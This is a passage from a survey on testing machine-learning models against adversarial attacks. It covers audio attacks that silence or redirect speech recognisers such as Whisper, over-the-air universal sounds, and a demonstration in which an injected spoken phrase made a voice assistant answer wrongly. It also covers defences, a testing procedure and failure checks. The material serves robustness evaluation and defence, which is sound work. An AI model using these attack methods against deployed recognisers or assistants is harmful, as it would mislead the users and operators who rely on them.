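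A penalty helps only if its weight is large enough. With Sun and colleagues' final noise, the SNR was −6.96 dB, meaning the noise had about five times the energy of the speech. Removing the masking penalty changed the SNR to −7.04 dB and the estimated sound quality from 1.632 to 1.625 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the penalty had almost no effect at the chosen weight. A larger weight improved the quality but sharply reduced the attack's success on transcription. Sun and colleagues describe the perceptual quality as high, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

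Makarov and colleagues also found that strict masking made attacks less effective. They attacked speech enhancement systems, which remove background noise, and tried to make them output a different sentence. On one system, when the adversarial noise could exceed the audible level by up to 20 dB, Whisper's transcript of the output had a WER of 23% against the attacker's sentence. When the noise could not exceed that level at all, the WER was 134%, so the attack failed.

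Strict masking didn't make the noise less intrusive. The SNR fell from 12.9 to 8.5 dB, and a standard speech-quality score fell from 3.14 to 2.58. The attack may have put a lot of energy into the few places the mask allowed. Testers should therefore have people listen to the result, even when the attack includes a model of hearing.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues combined masking with robustness to room acoustics in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). But in a comparison of earlier work, Liu and colleagues list the attack as untested over the air (through a real loudspeaker and microphone). These attacks from 2018 and 2019 also need the recording in advance, a new optimisation for each recording, and noise aligned with the speech sample by sample.

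### One sound for many recordings

A universal perturbation, like CAPX's reusable change to table rows, is computed once instead of being optimised separately for each recording. The attacker computes it by lowering the average loss over many training recordings. Because it can't exploit the details of a particular sentence, it generally needs to be louder. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier attacks tailored to single recordings could badly disrupt Whisper at SNRs of 35 to 45 dB. Sun and colleagues' universal noise is far louder, at an SNR of about −7 dB, though it also had to fool speaker recognisers and unfamiliar commercial services.

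The table compares this noise, DUAP, with two earlier universal attacks on transcription. Sun and colleagues tested them on 150 recordings and optimised DUAP only on Whisper.

| Attack | SNR | Whisper | DeepSpeech 2 | Tencent | Alibaba | iFlytek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues' attack | −21.8 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDDoS | −10.2 dB | 92.0% | 100% | 18.0% | 54.4% | 37.3% |
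| DUAP | −7.0 dB | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 60.0% |

The first attack's noise has about 150 times the energy of the speech, and Sun and colleagues say it makes the speech unintelligible. A failed transcript isn't an adversarial error if people can't understand the recording either.

DUAP beat AdvDDoS on all three commercial services with quieter noise, so loudness alone can't explain its success. But without a comparison with random noise at −7 dB, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the attack's design. Sun and colleagues also didn't report whether people could still transcribe the altered speech, and the sound quality scores come from software rather than listeners.

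Another universal attack plays a short sound before the speech rather than over it. In 2024, Raina, Ma and colleagues introduced a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce its end-of-text token first, so the decoder stops and the transcript is empty. Liu and colleagues put its success rate above 97%.

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested whether this sound could be quieter. On Whisper's tiny and small English models, lowering the limit on each sample from 0.02 to 0.005, a reduction of 12 dB, kept most of the effect. They also tried a less strict goal, partial suppression, which maximises the end token's average probability over the first few positions instead of the probability that it comes first, as in the original attack.

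| Model | Empty transcripts, original goal | Empty transcripts, partial suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 80.4% | 97.9% |
| Whisper small | 94.8% | 22.5% |

On the tiny model, the looser goal silenced more recordings than the strict one. On the small model it did much worse, and Wong and Shen say that this attack hadn't converged. They call partial suppression promising, but the evidence comes from one small model and mostly single runs. Another table in the paper is inconsistent, since it lists 99.5% empty transcripts and an average transcript length of 123 tokens for the same attack.

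### Disrupting speech while someone is talking

An attacker who wants to tailor noise to a live sentence has to prepare it before hearing the words it will cover. Xie and colleagues tried to predict those words with Llama 3, a language model from Meta. Their system transcribes one to four seconds of speech and gives the transcript to Llama 3, which predicts the next words. A separate network then generates three seconds of noise from the recorded sound and the predicted text.

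The system was trained against Wav2Vec 2.0 with a minimum signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Without an attack, the recogniser's word error rate (WER) was about 2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings of people reading aloud. Random noise of the same loudness raised the WER by at most 0.2 percentage points. With a one-second listening time and no delay, the attack raised it to 35.6%.

That figure assumes the noise is ready instantly. On the researchers' own hardware, preparing it took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds, almost all of it for the language model. Of the three delays tested, only the one-second delay is long enough. The table shows WERs averaged over the four listening times. "True words" means the network received the recogniser's transcript of the coming words instead of the predicted ones.

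| Delay | Sound and predicted words | Sound only | Sound and true words | One universal noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 13.8% | 14.2% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 13.6% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 18.1% | 12.2% | 12.8% |

At the realistic delay, the text improved the attack by about three percentage points on average, compared with 12 at zero delay. The best single result with a one-second delay was 19.0%. A faster language model could recover some of the lost improvement.

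With no delay, predicted words also worked better than true ones, so the predictions' accuracy can't explain their success. Xie and colleagues infer that having some text helps even if it is wrong. But they trained each version with a single random seed, and the results vary erratically. With a one-second listening time, for example, the version without text did better with a half-second delay (19.6%) than with none (15.2%). Some of the gaps may therefore be due to chance in training.

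PGD must have missed stronger attacks. It could use the whole recording and the correct transcript, so the noise generated by the new attack was also available to it, yet the new attack scored higher. Xie and colleagues instead treat PGD as an upper limit for gradient attacks, and take the higher score as evidence that language makes up for the missing sound. Short steps don't explain PGD's lower score, since 40 steps of a fifth of the budget can cross it several times.

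The experiment shows that brief, fairly quiet noise can damage a live transcript. It used only audio files, so it does not show that the attack would work in a room.

### When an attack on one recogniser fools another

Targeted attacks made by optimisation are unlikely to transfer between real speech recognisers, according to Xie and colleagues' summary of *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, 2022).

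One reason is that a targeted attack has to get a whole sequence right, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any serious error. If each of ten target words had an independent 70% chance of appearing in a second recogniser's transcript, all ten would appear only 2.8% of the time.

The Whisper-silencing sound is also targeted, because it must make the model output one particular token first. Wong and Shen found that a sound made for the tiny model never silenced the small one, and vice versa. The WER stayed between 33% and 37%, about the same as without an attack.

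Xie and colleagues' untargeted noise transferred partly between two CTC recognisers, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Noise made for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to 19.1%. Under the same conditions, noise made for HuBERT raised Wav2Vec 2.0's WER to at most 12.0%. The noise had almost no effect on the small Whisper model, whose WER stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to compensate for a short disturbance.

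*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a different attack, which transferred better between the two types of recogniser. It changes features of the recording instead of adding noise to the samples. WavLM, a network trained on unlabelled speech, first turns the recording into a sequence of feature vectors. The attack changes these features by up to 10% of their overall size, and a vocoder, a network that produces sound from features, then rebuilds the recording. This is similar to changing a compressed version of a table row and rebuilding the row from it.

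They computed the changes on the small Whisper model and tested the same files on other recognisers. The WER was 53.0% on the large Whisper model, 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on Wav2Vec 2.0. This doesn't contradict Xie and colleagues' result, because the attack transferred from Whisper to CTC models rather than from CTC models to Whisper. It also altered the whole recording and had no SNR limit.

Rebuilding a recording could cause errors by itself, but when Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6%. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47% and heard no difference between the original and altered versions in 86% of pairs. These listening tests are much better evidence that the correct transcript hadn't changed than an SNR or an automatic quality score.

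### Filters, compression and trained defences

Mu-law compression, used in telephone systems, stores quiet samples more finely than loud ones. Wong and Shen found that it gave no protection against the Whisper-silencing sound. A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, did weaken the attack. Recordings with 16,000 samples per second can contain frequencies up to 8 kHz, and the filter worked best when it removed those above 6.5 to 7 kHz. They tested the filter only on the tiny model with the original silencing goal, not with partial suppression.

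Liao and colleagues' results agree for the small Whisper model and also show how much the defence's effectiveness depends on the attack. The table gives word error rates (WERs) on LibriSpeech. VMI-FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM designed to transfer well between models, and AudioPure uses a diffusion model to clean the audio.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | AudioPure |
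|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 42.0% | 42.4% |
| Whisper-silencing sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Feature changes | 75.4% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 70.9% |

The filter almost completely removed the effect of the silencing sound, with a small loss of ordinary accuracy, but it hardly helped against the feature changes. A tester who used only the silencing sound would have judged all three defences excellent.

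The low figures for PGD don't show that these defences work against it either. Liao and colleagues generated every attack on the undefended model and then applied it to the defended ones. An attacker with white-box access could compute gradients on the adversarially trained model directly, or include the filter in the calculation. Both would probably raise the WER, but they tested neither.

The comparison between attacks is also approximate, because no single distance measure applies to a change to features, a sound added before the speech and noise added to every sample. Liao and colleagues therefore chose the strongest setting of each attack that still met minimum scores on automatic measures of sound quality.

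### Through a loudspeaker and a room

An attack on a file controls every sample that the recogniser receives. When the audio is played over the air, the loudspeaker and microphone weaken some frequencies, the room adds echoes, and other sounds mix in. Suppose an attack adds (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) to three samples, and the room returns an echo at half strength one sample later. The microphone then receives (0.01, −0.005, 0.005, 0.005). The second and third changes are half their intended size, and the echo also changes a fourth sample, which the attacker had left alone. A real room returns many more echoes, and they arrive later.

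To make an attack work when the sound is played aloud, attackers use expectation over transformation, which averages the loss over many simulated rooms, devices and background noises while they optimise the sound. The resulting attack is usually weaker than the best attack on a model that receives an exact copy of the file, but it doesn't depend on one exact echo.

Of the attacks from 2025 and 2026, the ones by Wong and Shen and by Xie and colleagues were tested only on audio files. Sun and colleagues also submitted recordings to commercial services, but they report no test through a loudspeaker.

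Liao and colleagues ran a small over-the-air test, playing 100 sentences spoken by three people through a loudspeaker and re-recording them with smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for the re-recorded originals and 78.2% for the re-recorded altered versions. Re-recording the originals is an essential control because it shows that the room and equipment caused few errors on their own. They made all the recordings indoors at a fixed volume, so the result may not hold in a noisy room or at a greater distance.

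*GhostPrefix*, from October 2026, provides the most extensive over-the-air evidence. Liu and colleagues optimised universal sounds, mostly one to two seconds long, with white-box access to the recogniser. The sound comes before the speech, so it doesn't need to line up with particular words. One version makes the recogniser add a phrase to the start of an otherwise correct transcript, and another replaces the whole transcript.

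On audio files, adding a phrase succeeded 97.6% of the time on average across 13 models of both types. The rest of the transcript had an average WER of 8.2% relative to the model's normal output. Liu and colleagues report results for replacing the whole transcript only for the eight models with a decoder, where it succeeded between 83.9% and 99.6% of the time. A CTC model labels each frame largely independently, so a short sound at the start has little influence on later words. Whisper, which has a decoder, can output the attacker's text followed by its end token, leaving the rest of the audio untranscribed.

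For the over-the-air tests, Liu and colleagues trained new sounds with simulated rooms and devices. The table gives success rates, with the average background noise in brackets.

| Setting | Whisper base: phrase added | Omnilingual ASR: phrase added | Omnilingual ASR: transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office (42 dB) | 92% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Apartment (60 dB) | 90% | 92% | 91.7% |
| Car, engine off (46 dB) | 97% | 100% | 96.7% |
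| Car, idling (50 dB) | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Car, driving (66 dB) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The attack also worked on live speech from five people whose voices weren't in the training data. In a demonstration with a voice assistant, the added phrase "Give me a wrong answer" led it to name Albuquerque as the capital of the United States.

These results are strong evidence that a universal sound can still work when played in a real room, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Indoors, the loudspeaker stood 20 cm from the laptop when the attack added a phrase to the transcript and 10 cm when it replaced the transcript. In open space, moving the loudspeaker from 20 cm to 2 m would make its sound 20 dB quieter at the microphone, though echoes in a room would make up some of the difference. The indoor tests used only two recordings of speech and the car tests only one, each played many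 times. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a sound made for one recogniser fools another, so the results don't apply to a commercial service whose parameters the attacker can't see.

The speech also can't mask a sound that comes before it. Liu and colleagues instead made the sounds resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Twenty listeners, unaware of the attack, rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for genuine sounds. People could evidently hear a difference, although they might not suspect an attack.

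It is also unclear whether the recogniser is making a mistake. If the sound audibly contained the words "Unlock the front door", transcribing them would be correct. Liu and colleagues note that such a prefix may sound like distorted speech if it doesn't resemble everyday sounds. In the voice-assistant demonstration, Zoom's transcription of the same scene left out the added phrase, which suggests that the words weren't obvious, but this is a single case and Zoom isn't a human listener. Participants in the listening study judged only how natural or unusual the sounds were. A better test would play each sound alone and ask people to write down any words they hear.

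## How to choose and check an attack for a given model

A tester can use the same procedure to choose and check an attack for a credit model, a spam filter or a speech recogniser, although no single attack suits all three. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) collected much of the advice behind this procedure after researchers, including several of its authors, had broken many newly published defences. Attacks on tabular and text models need extra steps to deal with invalid inputs.

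### The procedure

1. State what the attacker wants, can change and can see. For a fraud detector, the error that matters is fraud that passes as a normal payment. The US standards agency NIST also classifies attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge in its 2025 taxonomy.
2. Write down what makes an altered input valid. For a table, this means fixed features, ranges, categories and relations. For text and speech, it means deciding what people must still be able to read or hear. A tester who sets the rules after seeing the results may be tempted to pick the ones that suit the model.
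3. Check whether the model has a useful derivative. Compute the gradient on a few inputs, take a small step along it, and see whether the loss rises roughly as predicted.
4. If it does, run one gradient attack suited to the data, from about ten random starting points. Running both PGD and BIM adds little, because they are almost the same attack.
5. Run one search attack on the same inputs, with the same rules and the same ε.
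6. Discard invalid results and count them as failed attempts. The attack should continue after an invalid result, since a later attempt may produce a valid one.
7. Keep ε fixed and increase the number of steps or queries until the results settle. Then repeat the test at other values of ε.
8. Report the share of inputs that the model still gets right under every valid attack, along with its accuracy on unaltered inputs and all the attack settings.

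It is easy to stop an attack's search too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise, but one doubling may not be enough. When MOEVA's generations doubled from 50 to 100, RLN's robust accuracy on botnet traffic hardly changed, but it collapsed at 200. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on images often need more than 100,000 queries, while the Square Attack that Rajhans and Khawarev ran on tree ensembles had 150 queries.

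The final robust accuracy should combine the attacks' results input by input. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 records right. A gradient attack fools it on 40 of those and a search attack on 35, and 20 records are in both groups. Together the attacks fool the model on 55 records, so its robust accuracy is 35%. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 50%, and averaging the two would give 52.5%.

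### Five cases

The table applies the procedure to five models. In every case except the hosted classifier, the tester has the model's parameters.

| Model | Gradient attack | Search attack | A result is valid if | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural credit model | CAPGD | MOEVA, where CAPGD fails | It obeys every rule and the applicant is still a bad risk | CAPGD is fast, and MOEVA can handle rules that block a gradient |
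| XGBoost fraud model | None on the model itself | Universal Greedy, plus LT-Attack or the exact solver | The fraudster could make the transaction and still profit | The slope is zero, but the tester can read every split |
| Text classifier with known weights | HotFlip | Beam search for short texts, ranked greedy search for long ones | Readers still give the original label | Gradients shortlist replacements, and search measures their real effect |
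| Hosted text classifier that returns only labels | HotFlip on a surrogate | Label-only search from a text that already fools the classifier | Readers still give the original label | There are no scores to guide the search |
| Speech recogniser | PGD on the sound samples | SPSA, with random noise as a baseline | Listeners still write down the original words | Sound is close to continuous |

For the credit model, the tester must also check that the distance budget allows a category to change, which an L2 budget of 0.5 over one-hot columns does not.

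ZOO isn't an adequate test of the fraud model, since XGBoost looked almost unaffected by it on phishing data. The exact solver can rule out valid adversarial examples even if the tester can't give it all the rules for valid transactions. Valid transactions are a subset of all possible ones, so if a completed search finds no adversarial example within the budget, no valid one exists either. A failed LT-Attack doesn't show this, because its search isn't exhaustive. Altered records from a neural surrogate are an easy extra check, since they sometimes fool tree models better than a direct attack does.

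TextFooler needs scores to rank the words, so it can't attack the hosted classifier directly. The tester can attack a surrogate and submit the altered texts to the hosted classifier. If one of them changes the label, the tester restores the original words one at a time and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong. For a text with six replaced words, one pass takes six more queries. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this combination of surrogates and queries a hybrid attack in their review of attacks on tables.

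A tester whose organisation runs the hosted classifier should also test it with full access. Carlini and colleagues point out that a model that is robust to an attacker who knows everything is also robust to one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

Search can take many queries for speech. For a ten-second recording, estimating the gradient one sample at a time would take at least 160,001 queries per step. SPSA instead changes all the samples at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. This takes only two queries per random direction, but the estimate is noisy and the method has many settings that are hard to tune, so it is mainly useful here as a check on PGD. If the attacker would play the sound aloud, both PGD and SPSA also need to be run with simulated rooms and tested with a real loudspeaker.

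### Signs that an attack has failed

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack itself is faulty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and got around seven of them by fixing the gradient attack. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues describe six automatic checks for such faults.

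| Sign of failure | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the software returns an error | Approximate the part of the model that blocks it |
| Unstable loss | Tiny random changes alter the loss by an average of at least 10% | Average the loss over many random changes |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a different input | Save the best result from every step |
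| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total progress came in the last ten steps | Use more steps or longer ones |
| Failed transfer | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the full system | Include the whole system in the attack |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even when ε is unlimited | Change the loss |

Suppose an attack raises the loss from 0.2 to 2.2, and 0.1 of that rise comes in the last ten steps. That is 5% of the total rise, so the attack should run for longer.

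Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven defences for images, using 100 images for each. The original tests had found robust accuracies between 32% and 95%. After they fixed the attacks, none was above 9%. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of ten. The checks raised no alarm on two models whose original tests were sound. But most of the seven defences were already known to have faulty tests, and two sound cases are too few to show how often the checks raise false alarms.

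The simplest sign of a failing attack is a loss that doesn't rise. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the loss at each step for a single input. A line that stays flat from the start suggests a missing gradient, while one that jumps up and down suggests the steps are too long. If one part of the system blocks the gradient, such as a noise filter, the tester can run the filter normally but compute the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged. This works if the filter makes only small changes.

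A search attack that beats a white-box gradient attack is also a warning that the gradient attack is working poorly, because the gradient attack has more information. On phishing addresses, for example, CAPGD missed most of the records on which CAA could fool TabICL. The comparison should again be made input by input, since two attacks with the same average success rate can miss different records. When Rajhans and Khawarev attacked their neural network, PGD was weaker than FGSM, which was one warning, and a search attack could have provided a second. They ran no black-box attacks because they considered white-box attacks strictly stronger, but that is only sure to be true of the best possible white-box attack.

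Finally, accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the input with a genuine example of another class. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published image models that were meant to be robust, using ten images per model. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack failed on at least two images for every model, and on all ten for one. Pintor and colleagues therefore call the published results unreliable. The check shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how many adversarial examples it missed within the normal budget, where the search region is much smaller and has fewer places to get stuck.

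Passing all six checks doesn't prove that a model is robust, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more direct test, which is to plant adversarial examples in a modified version of the model and check whether the attack finds them. A bank could try something similar by training a fraud model to approve every payment from one email domain. An attack that can change the domain but misses this loophole is unlikely to find subtler ones.

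### Which checks to change for discrete inputs

The checks work for audio with little or no change. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that recognised four spoken keywords with 99% accuracy. They altered the spectrograms, converted them back to audio and ran that audio through the network. Accuracy fell to 0%, and none of the checks indicated a problem.

The test for unstable loss had to be changed for MalConv, a malware detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Byte 65 is no more similar in function to byte 66 than to byte 200, so a tiny change to a byte has no meaning. The modified test samples points near the byte's embedding and converts them back to real bytes. If the sampling distance is too small, every point converts back to the original byte, and the loss looks perfectly stable because the input hasn't changed. For tabular data, a tester could instead sample valid changes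 to a single feature.

The test for a missing gradient can also miss problems in tabular models, because it checks only whether the gradient as a whole is zero. If a network passes a gradient to its six numerical columns but not to its 99 categorical ones, the whole gradient isn't zero, so the test doesn't detect the problem. Checking each column separately would reveal it.

When an attack works with mixtures of words or categories, the tester should plot the loss on both the mixture and the valid input it is converted to, because the loss on the mixture may keep rising while the valid input stays the same.

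When inputs have to obey rules, a search may beat a gradient attack because of those rules rather than a fault in the model's gradient. The tester can find the cause by rerunning the gradient attack with some of the rules switched off. CAPGD succeeded against VIME on botnet traffic when only the packet-size limits were enforced, which showed that VIME's gradient was useful and that the other rules had stopped the attack.

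The test with an unlimited budget changes most for tabular models. With no limit, an image attack can turn any picture into any other, so it should always succeed. But a loan applicant can't change her age, and the model may reject every valid record with her fixed features, in which case the attack should fail. The tester should first look for a real record that has the same fixed features and a different prediction, and then check whether the attack can find one like it.

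This check would help with a result from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy. *TabularBench* reports that five undefended networks kept between 93% and 97% accuracy on malware data under CAA, and describes all of them as robust. But the data have 24,222 features, most of which appear in every relation, so the attack may have been unable to find valid changes. Pintor and colleagues got a clearer result when they tested an Android malware detector. The attack could only add objects to an app, and accuracy fell from 58% with five additions to 0% with 25.

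### Choosing a software tool

| Tool | Main use | Rules it can enforce | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) | Images, and other numerical inputs | Ranges and distance limits | The tester has to add relations between features |
| Foolbox | Images | Ranges and distance limits | It has no built-in treatment of categories |
| TextAttack | Text | Similarity, part of speech, number of changes | Its limits don't guarantee that a text keeps its meaning |
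| TabularBench | Neural networks for tables | Fixed features, ranges, types and relations | Its ready-made models don't include tree ensembles |
| AURORA | Tables, including tree ensembles | Whole numbers and one-hot categories | It doesn't enforce relations |

TabularBench is the best starting point for the neural credit model. It lets the tester write relations in a readable form and runs CAA. The tester could also connect its MOEVA search to XGBoost with some extra code.

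Silva and colleagues criticise general toolboxes such as ART for generating attacks but leaving the user to choose and interpret the measures. AURORA produces a single score instead, but ineffective attacks can raise its average. The average of 65 for the CatBoost intrusion detector included ZOO, which changed no predictions. Without ZOO, the published figures give an average of about 54, which would move the model from AURORA's "robust" category to "moderately robust". The worst-case score of 13 avoids this problem, but it uses the best single attack for each goal rather than combining attacks record by record.

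Maintenance matters because faults can persist in attack code. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in ART 1.11.0 and Foolbox 3.3.3 returned the last input it tried, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Against one image defence, the attack discarded a successful input this way for 33% of the images. Later versions may have fixed the fault, and a tester can avoid it in any version by saving every successful input as the attack runs.

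A recent paper, such as AURORA's (2026) or TabularBench's (2024), doesn't show that anyone still maintains the code. Before using any of the five tools, a tester should check its latest release and open bug reports, then run it on a model known to be weak.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about real attacks from worst-case tests. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues make this objection in the title of their 2023 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and couldn't identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack.

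*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit for network intrusion detectors. An outside attacker can't see the model's gradients, the system isn't designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the links between features rule out many changes. On this view, the most practical attacks are simple blind changes that require no knowledge of the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) adds that attackers can use methods other than adversarial examples. For example, a fraudster might find it easier to take over a trusted customer's account than to disguise a payment.

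However, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that gradient attacks don't happen. A bank may never discover a successful fraud, and even if it does, the altered payment doesn't show how the fraudster chose the changes. Carlini and colleagues also cite the long-standing security principle that a system shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret.

Worst-case tests are useful even without an attacker. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attack that looks for errors may find it much sooner.

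Failure under small L2 or L∞ changes doesn't always mean that a tabular model will fail under realistic conditions. The model may fail only on rows with fractional categories or impossible totals, which no attacker can submit, so the worst case is informative only if the row is valid. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, which is plausible for images.

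A tester can measure how much gradients would help an attacker by running the same attack with and without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models an attacker without gradients by choosing the candidate changes at random and keeping the rest of the attack the same. Reporting both versions, with the same number of trials, would show how much a model's safety depends on keeping its parameters secret.

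Suppose a fraud model keeps 85% accuracy against random candidates but only 20% against a gradient attack on a neural version of it. The bank must then decide whether it can rely on keeping the model secret. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may have a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. A fraud model probably doesn't meet these conditions, because replacing it means retraining, the new model may have the same weaknesses, and a patient fraudster could use the bank's decisions to train a surrogate.
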